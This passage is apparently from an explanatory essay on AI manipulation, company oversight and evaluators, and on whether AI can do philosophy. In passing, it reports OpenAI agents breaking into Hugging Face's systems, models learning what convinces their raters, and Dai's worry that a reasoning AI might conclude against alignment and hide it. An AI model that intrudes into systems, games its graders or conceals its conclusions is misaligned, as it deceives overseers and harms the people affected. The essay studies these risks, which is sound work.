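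The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues, since coups have always needed many people's cooperation and Claude should refuse to cooperate. But Anthropic writes the constitution, can change it, and exempts some specialised models from it. A director who wanted an obedient Claude could order a new one, though he would still need engineers to train it, and each would have a chance to object.

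| Rule | What it restricts | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that do or would probably do significant harm | National authorities | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation | The company, then the European Commission | For breaching the duties in the Act, a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
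| Google DeepMind's threshold | Release of a highly manipulative model without adequate safeguards | Google | No outside penalty |
| OpenAI's usage rules | Political campaigning and lobbying by users | OpenAI | Loss of the account |
| Anthropic's constitution | Manipulation by Claude, and help with illegitimate power | Anthropic | Retraining, with no outside penalty |

Under the three company rules, the company that might commit the misuse is often also the one that judges it. OpenAI can close a propagandist's account, but users have no such power over OpenAI. This is why both companies' promises to give outsiders access matter.

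### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the company's board.

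The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the auditors.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was a company it already did business with. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that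 on the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Evaluators can have a reason to be lenient with AI developers even when they take no money from them, because they depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two nonprofits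 stood by their findings but admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said weeks earlier that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control." Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

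Ten days later, Anthropic announced clearer terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. This improves on the earlier terms, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review altogether, although it made no redactions.

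### A disagreement with no referee

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that its models had not reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

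An outside body had thus publicly questioned a company's judgement about its own limit. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it would also be a convenient reason for hiding something embarrassing. Readers can't see the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

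The disagreement also had no automatic consequence. A few days later, Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not trigger the relevant threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate. METR can publish an objection, but unlike an overseer in the two-keyholder model, it cannot stop the action by refusing.

### OpenAI's narrower version

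OpenAI's arrangements began badly. In October it dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever its cause, that fear would hinder an evaluator who depends on interviews.

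On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to its models and systems. The terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are more modest. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm it. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study a single large training run.

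Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they meet. Although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the article's criticism agrees with that of Mowshowitz, who welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

Evaluators' tools would be imperfect even with full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test.

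The evaluators are also mostly looking for dangers other than developers using a model against the public. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR may report on Anthropic's practices, but it can't see customer data, so it would have difficulty finding out whether Claude manipulates the people who consult it. The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

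A more suitable check is still possible. An evaluator could examine the record of every change to a chatbot's instructions, see who approved each one, and compare the chatbot's answers before and after. Such a review might have caught the changes to Grok, and it would need far less access than studying a whole training run.

The accord has led to some progress, but slowly. On 3 December, the companies met government officials and agreed on their first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. Some states have gone further. California has passed laws setting up a process to validate AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering a bill,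 the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. If a public body approved the auditors, companies would no longer be free to pick a lenient one, but the body's officials would also need oversight.

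## The philosophical progress that would be needed

An auditor who found that new instructions had changed a chatbot's answers would still need a standard for distinguishing manipulation from honest argument, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Dai regards this as one case of a wider problem. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many hard philosophical questions, such as which beings matter morally and whether there are moral facts at all. Philosophers have debated such questions for centuries without settling them. A society with powerful AI could act on a wrong answer everywhere at once, and might make the mistake permanent.

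### Five ways it could end well

Dai at first saw three ways for AI to turn out well despite this difficulty, and other people's suggestions brought the number to five.

People could solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI. This leaves little room for error, because any mistake becomes part of the system. It could also tempt developers, especially those racing a competitor, to declare a problem solved when it isn't, since no experiment would prove them wrong. If AI systems take part in the debate beforehand, the answers with the most persuasive advocates may win.

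Alternatively, people could solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Mathematicians can recognise a valid proof without knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true. If people understood philosophical reasoning equally well, they could program it into an AI and let it work out the answers. But an error in the method could then affect every answer, and someone could easily hide a preference in the method. A director who wanted the AI to favour his religion could have it give extra weight to long-established beliefs, which looks like a neutral rule of reasoning.

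An AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them, without anyone needing a theory of it. But it might learn their weaknesses too. A model that learns from its teachers' approval may learn what convinces them, as models did in several training experiments. If earlier chatbots had shifted the teachers' values, the new system would learn the shifted values.

A slower plan is a long reflection, in which humanity would stop technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI's help. Dai considers it fairly likely that the work would take at least a century. He thinks he got the idea from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Everyone would have to stop, since a group that carried on would gain power over those who waited. Some authority would therefore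 need the means to stop anyone, and its leaders would hold that power for the whole period. Even with a 1% chance of misuse each year, misuse would be almost certain within a thousand years. Dai also suspects that people argue about morality partly to gain status, and more time would not change that.

Finally, AI systems could be corrigible to their users. Users who care about philosophy would have their AI protect them and obtain a fair share of the universe for them until somebody solves the philosophical problems. This needs no global agreement, but rivals, or even questions the AI asks them, could change what these users care about, whether or not anyone intends it. In one thought experiment, a kind AI makes people so happy that they never ask whether animals' suffering matters.

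A commenter objected that a list like this shows only a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, but that if people search for an easy solution for a long time and find only hard ones, the problem is probably hard. The commenter accepted this and gave the example of quantum gravity. Physicists expected to find a quantum theory of gravity after their success with other forces, but half a century later they had made very little progress.

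### What a designer would need to know

Some of these questions can wait, but a few bear directly on manipulation and power.

The most pressing question is how to tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive. With a usable answer, a designer could have an AI rank arguments by merit instead of by how convincing a user would find them. She could also reliably label examples for training a filter, which Dai says nobody can do today.

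For factual claims, designers can partly test how far a chatbot's methods favour the truth by comparing how persuasive it is when arguing for true and false claims. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o more than twice as persuasive against conspiracy theories as for them. But the test works only when someone can check which claims are false, so it can't be run on the question of what a woman owes her ageing parents.

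In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, the Anthropic philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which even asking the user fails. The AI can predict that one wording of its question will get one answer and another wording a different answer, so it chooses the answer by choosing the wording. A theory of manipulation would tell the designer which wordings are fair. Without one, the designer could at least have the AI show the user both wordings and explain that they tend to produce different answers.

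Designers also need to know whose reflection should count as correcting a person's values. In the football example, the numbers weren't enough to determine whether the gambler's later tastes were better than his earlier ones. With an answer, designers would know whose judgement to use when scoring the AI's actions during training.

Carlsmith doubts that there is always an objectively right way to extend moral ideas to new cases, such as medical experiments on pigs. People may still want an AI to extend them in a recognisably human way, though different people would extend them differently. If he is right, a designer can't leave the choice to a cleverer AI, because there may be no fact for it to discover. Someone would have to decide which way of reasoning to endorse before handing the work to the AI.

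The remaining question is how much power anyone should hold while the other questions are unsettled. A designer could use the answer to decide which requests need a second person's approval, which ones the AI should refuse outright and when a permission should expire. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. Its members could stop each other from misusing it, provided that they would not all gain from the same misuse. Another proposal is to forbid irreversible actions based on a philosophical answer, such as filling space with whatever one theory values most. This would postpone enormous benefits if the theory is right, and it faces Dai's objection that what counts as irreversible depends on what matters.

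### Learning from real people, answering to ideal ones

In 2018 Dai proposed a "hybrid approach" that might let an AI recover after people's values have been corrupted. The AI's final goal would be whatever a group of idealised people would conclude after reflection. These people might be simulated human brains living together in a familiar, supportive virtual world, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing would change too fast for their judgement. Running such simulations would take too much computing power, so the designers would hint to the AI that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from real people.

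Suppose an AI serves a town, and a propaganda campaign convinces the residents that newcomers deserve no help. An AI whose final goal is to do what the residents want will turn the newcomers away. An AI with the hybrid design treats the residents' views as evidence of what idealised versions of them would think. Once it is powerful enough to work that out directly, it can stop relying on the residents' views and correct the mistake.

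Shah first objected that people in a difficult situation often understand it better than people reasoning about it from somewhere safe. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah accepted this but pointed out that an idealised person would presumably refuse to be tortured, even if knowing what torture is like mattered to the decision.

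Vladimir Slepnev objected that the idealised people might conclude they were in a simulation and act differently because of it. Dai noted that selfish people might seek benefits for their simulated selves instead of the real people they were meant to represent. The design also doesn't settle whom to idealise, and a director who could choose would be tempted to pick himself and his friends.

Dai suggested that a powerful AI could undo the corruption of a user's values through superhuman persuasion, among other methods, but this repair is itself troubling. To Elsa, who loves jazz because a cult trained her to, an AI that talked her out of it would look like another manipulator, and it would be one if it bypassed her judgement. An AI that overrules living people because of what hypothetical idealised people would think is also hard to call corrigible, since the living people might have no way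 to correct it if its estimate of the idealised people were wrong.

Dai wants researchers to examine the approach early, because an AI that switches to it later probably won't reverse any corruption that has already happened.

### Whether AI could do the philosophy

Dai mainly fears that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, because philosophy gives AI less feedback to learn from. He also expects companies to invest more in technical ability because customers will pay more for it. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), he complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands, which image generators were notoriously bad at, than on its philosophical reasoning.

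Asking AI to solve metaphilosophy may not help, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. Dai asks how people who have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level would know whether AI's arguments were helping or misleading them.

Shah replied that technology may well advance faster than philosophy, but that AI makes matters worse only if it widens the gap more than would have happened without it. He saw some reasons to doubt that it would. People are only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them. A great deal of philosophical writing is also on the internet, while many scientific experiments produce little data. Dai answered that there are far more scientific papers than philosophical ones, and that real-world results can correct a scientific theory.

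Shah granted that philosophy probably has too little data for AI to learn it directly, and he removed his optimistic verdict from a newsletter he was drafting. He remained optimistic, partly because philosophical progress over the past few centuries seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had disrupted people's values. He admitted that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would think the same.

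Dai has since noticed a point on the other side, which is that AI could speed up philosophy more than science because philosophers don't have to wait for the results of experiments, as scientists often do. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, gives this as one reason for thinking that AI may become good at philosophy. Another is that people evidently know some things about philosophy, and AI could plausibly copy whatever lets them know these things. Improved versions of today's models might then make competent decisions while leaving many questions open. This is a fair argument about what AI could do, but people would still need a way to recognise when the copying has worked.

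Carlsmith expects that AI will eventually be able to extend human ethics to dilemmas about manipulation, because a superintelligent AI would know how people would do it. He worries more about whether the AI would be disposed to reason that way. To improve the odds, he recommends training AI on good examples of people applying a principle to a new situation, and studying how it behaves when researchers let it reflect in a contained setting.

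In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai writes that an AI that is both corrigible and wise would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. An AI that reasoned well might also conclude that it shouldn't be highly certain about aligning itself with humans, and then hide this conclusion.

A philosopher who had moved into AI safety told Dai that he hoped for more modest help from a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views to act on. It could map a question by listing every position, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers can spend their careers filling in a small part of such a map. Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has five serious replies, the tenth round alone contains nearly ten million replies. Someone has to choose which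 arguments to follow, and philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions.

How much AI can help also depends on what philosophy is. One commenter suggested that if Wittgenstein was right that its purpose is to clarify language, AI may already be close to the best human philosophers, because language models are good at criticising and clarifying text. This skill would be less useful against manipulation, since a manipulative message can be clear.

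Christiano expects AI to do much more of this work than people in the long run, and to make today's thinking about it obsolete. He worries about the damage before then, when companies may release AI that is better at manipulating people than at helping them work out what they want. He would therefore put effort into AI that helps people clarify their wishes. He also thinks designers of potentially manipulative products could protect many users, especially those with no strong views about how their preferences should change, by choosing good default settings.

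### Grading arguments without an answer key

Developers can train AI on mathematics and programming by checking its answers automatically, but in philosophy someone has to judge them. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments about a moral question, of which 10 are good. A careful judge gives top marks to 80% of the good arguments, but also to 10% of the bad ones. Eight good arguments and nine bad ones get top marks, so more than half of the rewarded arguments are bad. With further training, the model will write more of whatever fooled the judge. If the arguments had been mathematical proofs, a reliable proof-checking program would have rejected all the bad ones.

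In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by grading arguments instead of conclusions. People who can't agree on whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory may still agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. The researchers collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, AI safety, politics and other fields. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 overall, and also on points such as whether it attacked a central part of the position and how well the attack succeeded.

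One of the positions is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a weak objection because that premise only describes what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

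The researchers tested about 40 models on whether they ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly all of the critiques. Larger mistakes counted for more, so reversing two critiques that Cooper had rated 0.45 and 0.43 added only 0.02 to the error. GPT-5, the best model, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. The researchers also compared the ratings themselves. GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on average, while those of a second expert, Caspar Oesterheld, differed by 0.139. Stronger models released since then may agree with Cooper as closely as Oesterheld did.

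Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. In *Think Before You Lie*, similar reasoning made models more honest in moral dilemmas, but choosing to be honest is a different skill from noticing a bad argument.

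Several experts also rated 52 of the critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Most of their large disagreements shrank, and experts who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct could still largely agree on how strong the critique was. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling an intuition was.

This is encouraging evidence that people can grade philosophical arguments, at least within a small group. The researchers acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less. A model might also score well by recognising the style of AI writing instead of judging the arguments, because AI wrote about half of the critiques and these were disproportionately weak. The grades are also still human judgements, so a developer who used them as a reward could end up with a model that writes critiques to fool the raters.

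Law offers another way to test models on questions that lack agreed answers. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments because they disagree about what law is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces one test of whether models understand theories of law and another of whether they can apply them in legal reasoning. Graders can presumably agree on what a theory implies for a case without agreeing that the theory is right. But a model could pass both tests and still not help anyone choose between theories.

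Human graders may fail altogether if an AI becomes better at philosophy than they are. A 2026 Forethought podcast on whether to hand the most important decisions to AI discusses the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. But people who accept weird conclusions because a clever AI argues well for them are exposed to the kind of corruption Dai fears.

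### How much a pause would help

If people can't yet trust AI's philosophy, they could slow AI down until they can. In an exchange with Dai, MacAskill favoured slowing AI, and in particular pausing it at about human level, but he put the greatest value on short delays. He thought each doubling of the available time would be worth no more than the one before, so stretching a burst of rapid AI progress from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He also wanted people to prepare AI so that it could start working on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would, and to prevent the development of extremely partisan AI advisers that reinforce their users' views.

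Dai replied that long pauses could be worth much more if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them would spoil the result. His formula fits a case with four independent problems, where people have an even chance of solving each one without a pause and every decade of pause halves their chance of failing at it.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving any one problem | Chance of solving all four |
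|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

Each decade raises the chance of solving any single problem by half as much as the decade before. But the chance of solving all four rises by 27 percentage points in the second decade, slightly more than the 25 in the first. This result depends on needing all four solutions. If any three were enough for a fairly good future, the first decade would add 43 points and the second only 18, which is closer to MacAskill's view.

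MacAskill and Dai agree more about what to avoid. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warned against aiming at one particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses may also lock in errors nobody can see yet. He also said ChatGPT was already remarkably useful for analytic philosophy, which may help explain why he expects more from a short delay than Dai does.

### Ordinary honesty and consent

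Designers may need much less philosophy than Dai thinks. Parents don't define manipulation before teaching their children not to manipulate friends, and ordinary norms of honesty and consent cover many of the cases that arise in today's products. In the meditation app example, few companies would be willing to tell a grieving customer how the assistant chose those memories. A designer can forbid the practice for that reason alone, without deciding whether Noggle or Klenk has the better definition.

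Physics provides some support for this view. A mathematical problem in the quantum theory of electricity and light led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Others found a way to calculate with the theory anyway, and it became the most precise theory in physics, although the problem remains. The commenter who gave Dai this example expected AI safety to make adequate progress in the same way, without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison has a weakness, because the physicists could confirm their calculations by experiment, while people who use a rough idea of manipulation may never find out where it fails.

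Carlsmith makes the fullest case for needing less philosophy in a November 2025 essay, which argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely. He argues that an AI that accepts correction can be safe with imperfect values, although one trusted to run the universe forever might need exactly the right ones. He compares an AI with imperfect values to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though strange inputs fool it.

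In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith adds that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. People also make philosophical mistakes all the time and still get by. Less may be at stake in borderline cases. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. As they always have, people must take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path in advance.

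However, he makes an exception for manipulation. If AI systematically manipulated humanity, he thinks the result could be a permanent catastrophe, and he considers the present understanding of manipulation quite underdeveloped. Brainwashing is an obvious case, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. Parents and advertisers can only guess how people will react to what they say, whereas a far more capable AI might predict the reaction to every sentence. People could leave many other difficult questions until AI can help, but they can't do this with manipulation, because the AI that helped them would already be in a position to manipulate them.

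Ordinary norms already have gaps, since true statements can mislead and consent to each conversation isn't consent to their combined effect. Developers could try to keep AI from becoming much more persuasive, for example by restricting it to narrow tasks. But it is hard to imagine an AI that plans brilliantly and understands people well enough to serve them, yet can't persuade them. How soon ordinary norms stop being enough depends on how well AI can predict an individual's reactions. In the contest with elite debaters, AI's main advantage still seemed to be speed.
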